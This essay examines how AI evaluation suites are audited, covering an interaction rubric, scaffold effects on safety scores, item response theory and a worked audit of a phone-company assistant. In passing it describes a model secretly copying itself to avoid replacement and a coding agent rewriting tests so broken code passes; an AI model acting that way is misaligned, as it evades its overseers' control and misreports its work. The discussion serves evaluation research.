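The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The newsletter compares scores on the animal-welfare benchmark with scores on logic puzzles for only six models, and calls the correlation weak evidence. The correlation might arise because more capable models know more about how elephants are treated. DeepSeek's reasoning also refers to a user planning a trip, so it doesn't show that the model suspected a test. It would be more convincing to hide the choice inside a long task, such as booking a whole holiday, and check whether the model still raised the issue.

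### From full coverage to safety

A suite could score every property on an auditor's list, and the model could still fail the tests for all of them. Coverage shows only that a test exists, so a safety claim also needs the results and a reason to think they are good enough.

Good results wouldn't settle the matter either, because the list may leave out serious harms. None of the eight dimensions in the Vishwarupe rubric is about refusing harmful requests, so a model could do well on most of them while helping a fraudster by asking sensible questions about the target, remembering the details, and explaining how to check the forged documents for mistakes.

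Scores can also lose their meaning once people depend on them. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a safety benchmark that regulators adopt for compliance. Developers train their models to do well on its questions, and scores rise while other risks stay the same. A convincing safety case would therefore start from the harms a particular product could cause and set an acceptable level for each. It would then need tests of the finished product and monitoring after release for harms nobody had listed.

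### Whether the rubric decides the result

Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rubric comes from research on human-computer interaction and "encodes what you want to find". A rubric written around deception or sabotage would have produced a very different table.

They reply that they never claimed the rubric was neutral or complete, and that another rubric would add to their findings without overturning them. They also link three of their dimensions to established topics in AI safety. Verification support corresponds to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. Specification handling corresponds to specification gaming, where a model meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Steerability corresponds to supervising a model's steps as well as its final answer.

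The first part of the reply is right, because whether a scoring rule gives points for citations doesn't depend on why someone decided to look. The links to AI safety are weaker, since a coding agent could ask excellent questions about what a user wants and then rewrite the tests so that broken code passes. Vishwarupe and colleagues also find no clear counterpart for retention and grounding, and take this as a sign that their rubric adds something new. But if they treat both a match and a missing match as support for the rubric, the comparison can't count against it.

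The objection has more force against the broader claim that the field neglects interaction. Only 8% of the cells in the audit have a 2, but any list of eight specific properties might give mostly zeros when applied to narrow tests. A second rubric could settle this. A team from another research tradition would write eight dimensions, such as deception and refusal of harmful requests, without seeing the first table. The same coders would then apply both rubrics to benchmarks that neither team had picked.

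If both rubrics produced a 2 in about 8% of cells, the low figure would mostly reflect how narrow benchmarks are. If the safety rubric reached 30%, that would be good evidence that benchmark makers neglect interaction in particular. Neither result would show which gaps do more harm. Researchers would need evidence from real use, such as incident records, to determine that.

### Why testing the model may not be enough

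Vishwarupe and colleagues want the audit to support a more general argument about what tests of a model can prove. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold and C is the context, meaning the users, their tasks and whoever oversees the system. Their argument has four premises:

1. Deployed behaviour depends on M, S and C together.
2. Two deployments can have the same M and behave differently because S or C differs, as with the two clinics that use one model in different ways.
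3. A test of the model either holds S and C fixed or treats them as irrelevant.
4. In real deployments S and C vary, and the differences matter.

They conclude that testing the model alone cannot identify how a deployed system will behave.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third needs a small correction because every test gives the model some input. Even a bare benchmark question tests the model in one very simple scaffold.

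Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A test that "cannot identify" the answer doesn't determine it exactly, but it can still provide evidence. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for weapon designs in a test. A company that builds on the model has learned nearly everything it needs from the test if ordinary scaffolds change that rate by at most two percentage points, but very little if they change it by 40. The formula doesn't show how much scaffolds change the rate.

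Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect large differences between a model's questionnaire answers and an agent's behaviour. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. A real agent would have to pick this up from an email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and it would act through software tools instead of answering yes or no. Inferring the agent's behaviour from the questionnaire requires assuming that the answers carry over to a model with a scaffold, and that behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt the first assumption but concede that whether it holds is still an open empirical question.

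Before the audit, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that people wrongly treat safety as something a model has by itself. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, points out that changing the model is sometimes the best way to make a system safer. These positions are compatible. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for weapon designs, and a company that puts the model in a product should still check that the product refuses them.

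Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and claim that evidence from one level gives an "upper bound" for claims about a higher level, so that a deployed system could do no better than its model did in testing. This doesn't follow from the argument, because a scaffold can improve behaviour as well as damage it, and their own experiment includes a clear example of improvement.

### The 180-transcript experiment

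In this experiment, they gave 15 prompts to each of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. The prompts were medical, legal and technical questions. Twelve left out information that a good answer would need, and three were complete. The scaffolds were four system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question:

- a plain chatbot prompt
- a prompt to clarify the request before answering
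- a prompt to propose a plan and wait for the user's approval
- a prompt to state confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer

This produced 60 transcripts per model. The audit's two coders scored them from 0 to 2 on specification handling, steerability and verification support, without seeing which system prompt the model had received. These are the average scores for verification support on the 12 incomplete questions:

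| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum in all 12 transcripts. It did not change GPT-4o's average, and Llama's average was lower than with the plain prompt.

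Twelve transcripts per condition are enough to establish Claude's very large change but too few to interpret Llama's decline, since a single transcript that goes from 0 to 2 moves the average by 0.17. The differences between Llama's four averages were not statistically significant (p = 0.063). However, the analysis ignored that the same 12 questions appeared under every prompt, and comparing answers to the same question might have given a clearer result.

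Claude's improvement mainly shows that it followed the instruction in the verification prompt. That instruction was to state its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer, and answers score a 2 on the rubric for much the same things. The blinding helped less here than it would elsewhere, because a confidence level and a list of checks at the end of an answer make it easy to guess which prompt produced it.

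GPT-4o's failure to respond is more puzzling. To illustrate the four scaffolds, Vishwarupe and colleagues print a GPT-4o conversation about lisinopril and potassium, which they say is not from the experiment. With the verification prompt, the reply includes a moderate confidence rating, a list of assumptions and a recommendation for a blood test, and they score it as a 2. If GPT-4o can do this when asked, an average of 0.33 in the experiment needs an explanation, such as a difference in the exact prompt. Reading the 12 transcripts would be the quickest way to find one.

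They also infer from the complete questions that Claude has a learned habit of supporting verification even when it isn't needed, since it averaged 0.75 for verification support on these and 0.79 on the incomplete ones. But both averages include answers to the verification prompt, which always asks for this support. And a user who has supplied all the relevant facts may still want to check the answer.

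No users took part, so the experiment can't show that anyone verified an answer better. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge the small scale and propose a larger study with participants to measure whether their trust in the answers matches how often the answers are right. Given how explanations backfired in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, that result would matter much more than another rise in the rubric score.

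The experiment supports the fourth premise, because changing one prompt greatly changed Claude's behaviour. It doesn't support the further claim in the paper's abstract that the gap "cannot be closed at the model level". With the plain prompt, Llama scored 1.25 and GPT-4o 0.33, so models can differ a lot in verification support without a special scaffold. Llama's score also shows that a system can do fairly well on a property that none of the audited benchmarks measures.

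### Testing a model across several scaffolds

A natural response to the argument is to test each model in several scaffolds and see how much the results change. Researchers have done this on a larger scale, mostly for agents.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls and combines the results, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

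Scores for individual models changed much more than the averages. On a test of sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This was partly because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the model answered an open question instead. In a separate comparison without this scaffold, removing the options still changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. Gringras attributes that change to how the answers were scored, since a program marked one format and a language model marked the other. Some of the scaffold's apparent effect on safety may therefore come from changes to the test.

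Scaffolds can also change how models rank. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 τ-bench shopping tasks in each of four scaffolds. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. It tied for first in one scaffold and came last in another. With so few tasks, some of this variation could be due to chance.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably each of 22 agent benchmarks ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves.

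Adding more tasks doesn't solve this. According to their analysis, the highest reliability that a benchmark can reach for ranking models, even with unlimited tasks, is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / number of scaffolds]

The first variance reflects differences between models that hold across scaffolds, and the second reflects how much better some models do with particular scaffolds. If the two are equal, the limit is 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. Nine of the benchmarks came from a leaderboard that had tried only two or three scaffolds on each.

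*Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It used a statistical model to separate the contributions of 38 language models from those of their scaffolds on a set of coding tasks. Its estimates of the models' ability correlated at 0.974 with estimates from a single fixed scaffold. The agreement is partly built in, because the full data included the fixed-scaffold results and the average model had results from only about three scaffolds. But it suggests that coding ability, at least, largely carries over from one scaffold to another.

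Testing across scaffolds can therefore partly answer the argument by showing that a model behaves similarly in the kinds of scaffold that researchers tried. This justifies a claim about the model within that range, but it can't rule out unexpected behavior in an unusual scaffold. Before Gringras ran the test, few people would have guessed that map-reduce would move two models in opposite directions. These studies also provide little evidence about context, such as whether a hurried nurse reads a warning. A company that wants to make a claim about one product would do better to test that product.

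### What models' scores can add

Statistical studies of models' scores can show whether two benchmarks with different names rank models the same way, which reading the scoring rules can't establish.

The simplest approach is to correlate safety scores with general capability. Gringras cites earlier research that found a strong correlation. When a developer's new model improves on a safety benchmark, the developer may therefore only have made it more capable. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, because a model that knows more may really be more truthful. Comparing models of similar capability better shows what else affects the safety score.

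Item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams, works with individual questions. It estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones (its discrimination). In a common version,

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. If the model's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 88% on a question with a discrimination of 2, but only 62% on one with a discrimination of 0.5. A question that every model passes does not help compare them.

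Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, with answers from 192 models. Three underlying abilities explained 77% of the variation between models. They named these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, based on the content of the benchmarks, but say the names need more validation.

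HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward models for refusing harmful requests, produced very similar rankings. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its scores tended to fall as the other two rose. An average of the three would count refusal twice and then partly cancel it out. Reading the scoring rules would reveal the conflict, but not how strong it is in practice.

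Similar rankings don't prove that two benchmarks measure the same property. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that two related abilities can produce the same pattern of scores as one general ability that affects everything, so no one can tell from the scores which explanation is right. For example, models might refuse both fraud and weapons requests because their developers trained them to refuse both. A future model trained to refuse only fraud requests could do well on a fraud benchmark and badly on a weapons benchmark, so dropping either one as redundant would be risky.

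These methods also can't detect a property that no question tests. If none of the 5,000 questions gives points for citations, analyzing the marks won't reveal the omission. Someone has to read the scoring rules to notice it.

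## Auditing an evaluation suite from start to finish

Suppose a phone company wants to put an AI assistant in its customer chat to explain bills, change plans and issue refunds. The assistant would run on a developer's model, follow the company's instructions and use its billing software. The team that built it says it's ready, citing good scores on IFEval, TruthfulQA, WildBench and τ-bench. The codes for these four benchmarks are the ones Vishwarupe and colleagues published.

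### Stating the claim

"Ready for use" doesn't specify what the assistant has to do, so no test result could contradict it. The team could instead write that when customers ask about bills or plans, the assistant does five things, each matching a dimension in the rubric.

| What the assistant does | Dimension | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about unclear requests | D1 Specification handling | A customer with two phone lines asks to cancel "my plan", and it cancels the wrong one |
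| Lets customers stop or change what it is about to do | D2 Process steerability | It switches a customer's plan before they have seen the new price |
| Helps customers check its answers | D3 Verification support | It tells a customer that a charge is correct without identifying the call or rule behind it |
| Keeps track of what customers have told it | D4 Multi-turn retention | It posts a SIM card to the home of a customer who has just said they are abroad |
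| Follows company policy | D8 Workflow realism | It refunds a fee that only a manager may refund |

The claim needs a 2 on each of these dimensions, because a 1 can mean that a property appears in a benchmark without being measured. The team needs no evidence about grounding, repair burden or personalisation, because the claim doesn't mention them.

A customer-service assistant also has to quote prices accurately and avoid revealing one customer's details to another. The rubric has no dimension for either, so the team would have to write anchors for both and code the benchmarks against them itself.

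### Combining the rows

To see what a suite covers, the team can take the highest code among its benchmarks on each dimension. This shows whether at least one test scores the property. Adding the codes would be misleading, because two benchmarks coded 1 would look the same as one coded 2, even if neither of the two measured the property. An average would fall whenever the team added a specialised test, even though the suite had lost no evidence.

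| Tests | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | D7 | D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WildBench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| τ-bench | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Original suite** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **With Rifts** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **With Rifts, CURATe and Common Ground** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

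The suite's row is the same as τ-bench's, so the other three benchmarks add nothing on this rubric. Without τ-bench, the suite would have only two 1s.

The other three benchmarks do measure things outside the rubric. IFEval is useful if the company's replies have to stay under a certain length, and WildBench gives some idea of how well the model handles varied requests. TruthfulQA is less relevant because it tests common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and a model can avoid those and still misquote a roaming charge.

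The original suite scores 2 on retention and workflow realism, as the claim requires, but falls short on specification handling, steerability and verification support. Adding Rifts closes the gap in specification handling. Even with all four interactional benchmarks, steerability stays at 1 and verification support at 0.

The gap in specification handling depends on τ-bench's final code of 1, and one of the two coders gave it a 2. The scoring rule supports the 1, because an agent that guessed which phone line a customer meant instead of asking would still pass if it guessed right.

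### Why the highest code can overstate coverage

A benchmark can get a 2 for a property that very few of its tasks score. For example, a benchmark might have 500 tasks, five of which take away the point if the model doesn't clarify an unclear request. An assistant that never asked for clarification could fail all five and still score 99%, and the combined row would still show a 2 for clarification.

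The people in a benchmark may also differ from the product's users. Rifts takes its conversations from existing collections, including general chatbot logs from WildChat and Bing Chat. Someone who wants help with an essay may be happy to answer three questions first, while someone angry about a bill may leave after one. τ-bench is closer to the phone company's situation, but its customers are simulated and deal with a shop or an airline.

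The team should therefore count the relevant tasks behind each 2 and record who the users are. The published codes don't include these counts, so someone has to read the tasks.

### Webb's criteria

People who design school exams have a similar problem. US states publish standards for what pupils should learn, and panels of teachers and other experts check whether the exams match them. Webb's *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education* (1997) sets out a method for this, which NCME's training module *Content Alignment in Standards based Educational Assessment* (2025) describes as one of the most popular.

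In *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments* (Webb, 2006), eight reviewers spent three days comparing Wisconsin's reading tests with the state's standards. Each standard, such as analysing a text, contains more specific objectives. The reviewers first agreed on how demanding each objective was. Then, working separately, they rated how demanding each test question was and matched it to up to three objectives.

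In a benchmark audit, the dimensions are the standards, the behaviours within each dimension are the objectives, and the tasks are the exam questions. The auditor can then turn Webb's four criteria into questions about the phone company's suite.

| Webb's criterion | His minimum | Question for the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Six questions per standard | How many tasks score the handling of unclear requests? |
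| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | Half the questions are at least as demanding as the standard, on a scale from recall (1) to extended thinking (4) | Are the tasks as hard as real requests, for instance in a long conversation? |
| Range-of-knowledge correspondence | Half the objectives have at least one question | How many kinds of unclear request do the tasks include? |
| Balance of representation | An index of 0.7 | Are the tasks spread over those kinds, or do most test the same one? |

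In five of the seven grades, Wisconsin could reach full alignment by replacing three or fewer questions. Grade 3 needed eight replacements and grade 4 needed ten, mainly harder questions about analysing texts. A benchmark audit that only assigns codes of 0, 1 or 2 can't show how many questions to replace or what kind to add.

The balance index compares the actual spread of questions with an even one:

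balance = 1 − ½ × Σ |1/O − I(k)/H|

O is the number of objectives with at least one question, I(k) is the number of questions matched to objective k, and H is the total number of matches. The sum runs over the O objectives, and the formula gives 1 when the matches are spread evenly across them.

Suppose the team finds 20 tasks in its suite that score the handling of unclear requests. In 12 the customer leaves out a detail, in four they use an ambiguous phrase such as "my plan", in three they ask for something the assistant can't do, and in one they contradict themselves. The shares are 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and an even spread would be 0.25 each. The differences are 0.35, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which add up to 0.70. The balance is 1 minus half that sum, or 0.65. Webb counts a balance between 0.6 and 0.7 as "weakly" meeting the criterion.

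The index has a serious flaw, because it can rise when the suite tests less. If the team deletes the only task with a self-contradictory customer, the formula leaves out that kind of request and compares each of the other three shares with one third. The balance rises to 0.70, which is just enough to pass. The suite also still passes on the number of tasks (19) and on range (three of four kinds). So the team should always report the balance with a list of the behaviours that have no tasks.

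In *Webb Alignment Criteria*, reviewers also flag questions that are hard for the wrong reason, such as needing specialised knowledge unrelated to the standard. Reviewers in the Wisconsin study also looked for questions that someone could answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. Some τ-bench tasks have this second problem because an agent can pass them by doing nothing, so the team should leave them out when it counts relevant tasks.

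### Thresholds that shouldn't be carried over

Webb's minimums are conventions. *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments* describes them as "pragmatic decisions" and accepts that judgements of alignment are partly subjective. They aren't compulsory even in education. The U.S. Department of Education's conference slides, *Alignment* (2023), call it a misconception that the department's reviewers accept only evidence based on Webb's methods.

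The minimum of six questions comes from an estimate of how consistently an exam separates pupils who have mastered a standard from those who haven't. With six questions and a pass mark at the average score, about 63% of pupils would get the same result on two equivalent exams. Deciding each result by a coin toss would give 50%, so six questions is a low minimum even for school exams.

Six tasks are far too few for the phone company. An assistant that passed all six could still have a true failure rate as high as 39% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). By the same formula that applies to samples of benchmarks, the team would need 59 tasks without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, and those tasks would have to be a random sample of what customers ask.

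Webb requires half the questions to be demanding so that a pupil can't pass on the easy ones alone. If three of six questions are hard and the pass mark is four, for example, the pupil must get at least one hard question right. The company has no reason to be satisfied with one success on a hard task, and would learn more from scoring the hard tasks separately.

The 50% minimum for range is the least suitable of the four. An exam has room for only a limited number of questions, but an automated test can be much longer. A suite used to claim that the assistant handles all four kinds of unclear request needs separate tasks for each kind.

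The balance score of 0.7 is based on the assumption that every objective deserves equal weight. If the company's records show that 60% of unclear requests leave out a detail, then 12 tasks out of 20 is the right number for that kind of request. The team can replace 1/O in the formula with the share of tasks it wants for each kind. Those shares should reflect harm as well as frequency, since a rare misunderstanding that cuts off someone's phone may deserve more tasks than a common one that delays them by a minute.

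### Closing the gaps

When a suite has no good test for part of the claim, the team can add a test, extend the scoring of an existing test, or narrow the claim. The phone company's three gaps call for different responses.

The team can raise the code for specification handling from 1 to 2 by adding Rifts. The conversations in Rifts aren't about phone bills, so the team should also write its own tasks from old customer chats, after removing personal details. Adding a test makes the most sense when a suitable one exists or the company has the material to build one.

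None of the 16 audited benchmarks measures verification support, so the team would have to look elsewhere for a test to add. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest extending existing benchmarks, for example by having MT-Bench also score whether an answer helps the user check it. The phone company could similarly keep τ-bench's tasks and add a second score for whether the reply states the amount, the correct policy rule and a reference number that the customer can look up. An agent that did nothing would then no longer get full marks on a task where the right action is to refuse a refund.

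The team would have to report this second score separately, because nobody else's τ-bench results include it. The team should also test whether high-scoring replies help real customers catch wrong charges, since explanations can make people worse at spotting errors.

For steerability, the simplest response is to stop claiming that customers can control what the assistant does. The team also has to restrict how the product is used, because customers would face the same risk if the assistant could still change plans by itself. For example, the assistant could prepare each change and leave an employee to confirm it with the customer and carry it out. The team would then need to rerun its tests with this arrangement, because it changes the system.

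After these steps, the combined row would be 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 if coders agree to give the new τ-bench score a 2 for verification support. The revised claim no longer depends on the steerability code.

### What the audit report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the audit and see where a different decision would change the conclusion. For the phone company, that means publishing:

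- the claim, in its original and narrowed versions, with the dimensions it needs
- the sample, including why the team chose the four original benchmarks and that it added Rifts after finding a gap
- the rubric, with the anchors for any dimensions the team wrote itself, such as accurate prices
- both coders' original codes, the evidence for them and the number of tasks behind each 2
- agreement on each dimension, as a plain count, since five benchmarks are too few for a stable kappa
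- the reconciliation log, with a note that the gap in specification handling disappears if τ-bench gets the higher code
- the date, the version of each benchmark and of the model, and the instructions and tools used in the tests

The coders' original codes are worth publishing even when the coders mostly agree. In the Wisconsin study, Webb averaged the reviewers' judgements and treated differences between them as legitimate. *Alignment of mathematics state-level standards and assessments* (Webb, Herman and Webb, 2006) found that accounting for disagreement made the match between exams and standards look weaker and changed which standards seemed well covered.

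If the company relied on published codes, the report should state that and show that someone checked the codes that matter. Here, those are τ-bench's 2s for retention and workflow realism, and Rifts' 2 for specification handling.

### The alignment profile

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a shorter summary, called an alignment profile, for any paper that claims a system is aligned. It has six rows, and "not measured" is an acceptable entry. After closing the gaps, the phone company might fill it in like this.

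| Row | The phone company's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim level | Interaction |
| Model-level evidence | The developer's description of how it trained the model, and scores on IFEval, TruthfulQA and WildBench |
| Interactional evidence | D1, D3, D4 and D8 tested, with a score for each; control by the customer (D2) not measured; D5 to D7 not part of the claim |
| Scaffolding | The company's instructions and billing tools, the same in every τ-bench and in-house test |
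| Deployment context | Simulated customers with questions about bills and plans; employees carry out all changes |
| Scope of claim | This version of the model, with these instructions and tools, for requests in English about bills and plans |

The first row is the most useful. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish claims about a model's training, its responses to fixed inputs, how it interacts, and a whole system deployed in an organisation. "Ready for use" is a claim about deployment. But the company has tested its assistant only on simulated customers and recorded conversations, so for now it can make a claim only about interaction. A trial with a few real customers would give it evidence about deployment.

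Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a team can hide a bad result by marking the property "not measured". They argue that a reviewer would notice if a team made a claim about deployment but measured no interactional properties. That is probably true, but a team that omits only one embarrassing test would be much harder to catch. The profile also has no row for the number of tasks or the benchmark versions, so it can't replace the full report.

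### Evaluation Cards

A related problem is that published scores often lack the information needed to interpret them. To address this, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that combines scores from leaderboards, developers and independent testers with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

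The tool shows four things about the evidence:

- whether the report includes the basic settings needed to run the test again
- how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available
- whether the score comes from the model's developer or someone else
- whether different sources report similar scores for the same model

Of the results it covers, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of a reply. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score. A phone company that copies a τ-bench score from a developer's announcement therefore probably can't tell how the developer ran the test or compare the score with an independent one.

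The tool also records which benchmark, which part of it, and which metric each score comes from. This would stop the company from citing "a τ-bench score" without saying whether it came from the airline tasks or the shop tasks.

Reuel and colleagues base their conclusion that benchmarks are poorly documented on the median benchmark, which has only 10.7% of its fields filled in. This median may be low mostly because the tool hasn't processed many of the benchmarks' papers yet. The tool takes most of this information from automatically generated descriptions, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a description are 93% complete and the rest are 11% complete.

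Their example of conflicting scores has a similar weakness. One organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that they filled in the fields. The tool therefore gives no grades or pass marks. The phone company could have fully documented all four benchmarks in its original suite, including every setting and version, and still had no test of whether customers can check a bill.

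### Common failures

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is too vague to test | It uses a word such as "ready" or "safe" without naming users or tasks | List the behaviours that would prove it wrong |
| The sample can't challenge the expected result | Every benchmark added later fits the pattern | Add the benchmarks most likely to score the missing property |
| The rubric leaves out what the benchmarks measure | Well-known benchmarks get only zeros | Include some properties that the auditors expect to find |
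| Coders credit a benchmark's topic or data | The supporting quotation doesn't mention scoring | Require a passage from the scoring rule or the judge's instructions |
| Coders share a misreading | They agree perfectly, but the evidence doesn't meet the anchor | Have an outsider check a sample of the codes they agreed on |
| Reconciliation favours the conclusion | Most disputed codes in a study of gaps end up at the lower value | Recalculate the results with the higher codes |
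| A language model applies a label indiscriminately | Most questions in one benchmark get the same unlikely label | Read 20 of them and measure errors separately for each benchmark |
| Partial coverage passes for measurement | Coverage falls sharply when only the 2s count | Report the 2s separately |
| One benchmark carries the whole suite | The combined row matches a single benchmark's row | Remove each benchmark in turn and report what is left |
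| A 2 depends on a handful of tasks | The overall score barely changes when the model fails all of them | Count the relevant tasks and score them separately |
| The claim narrows but the product doesn't | The system still does what the team no longer makes claims about | Restrict the product or test the behaviour |
| The audit is out of date | The model, instructions, tools or benchmark version has changed | Repeat the affected tests, and recode any benchmark whose scoring has changed |
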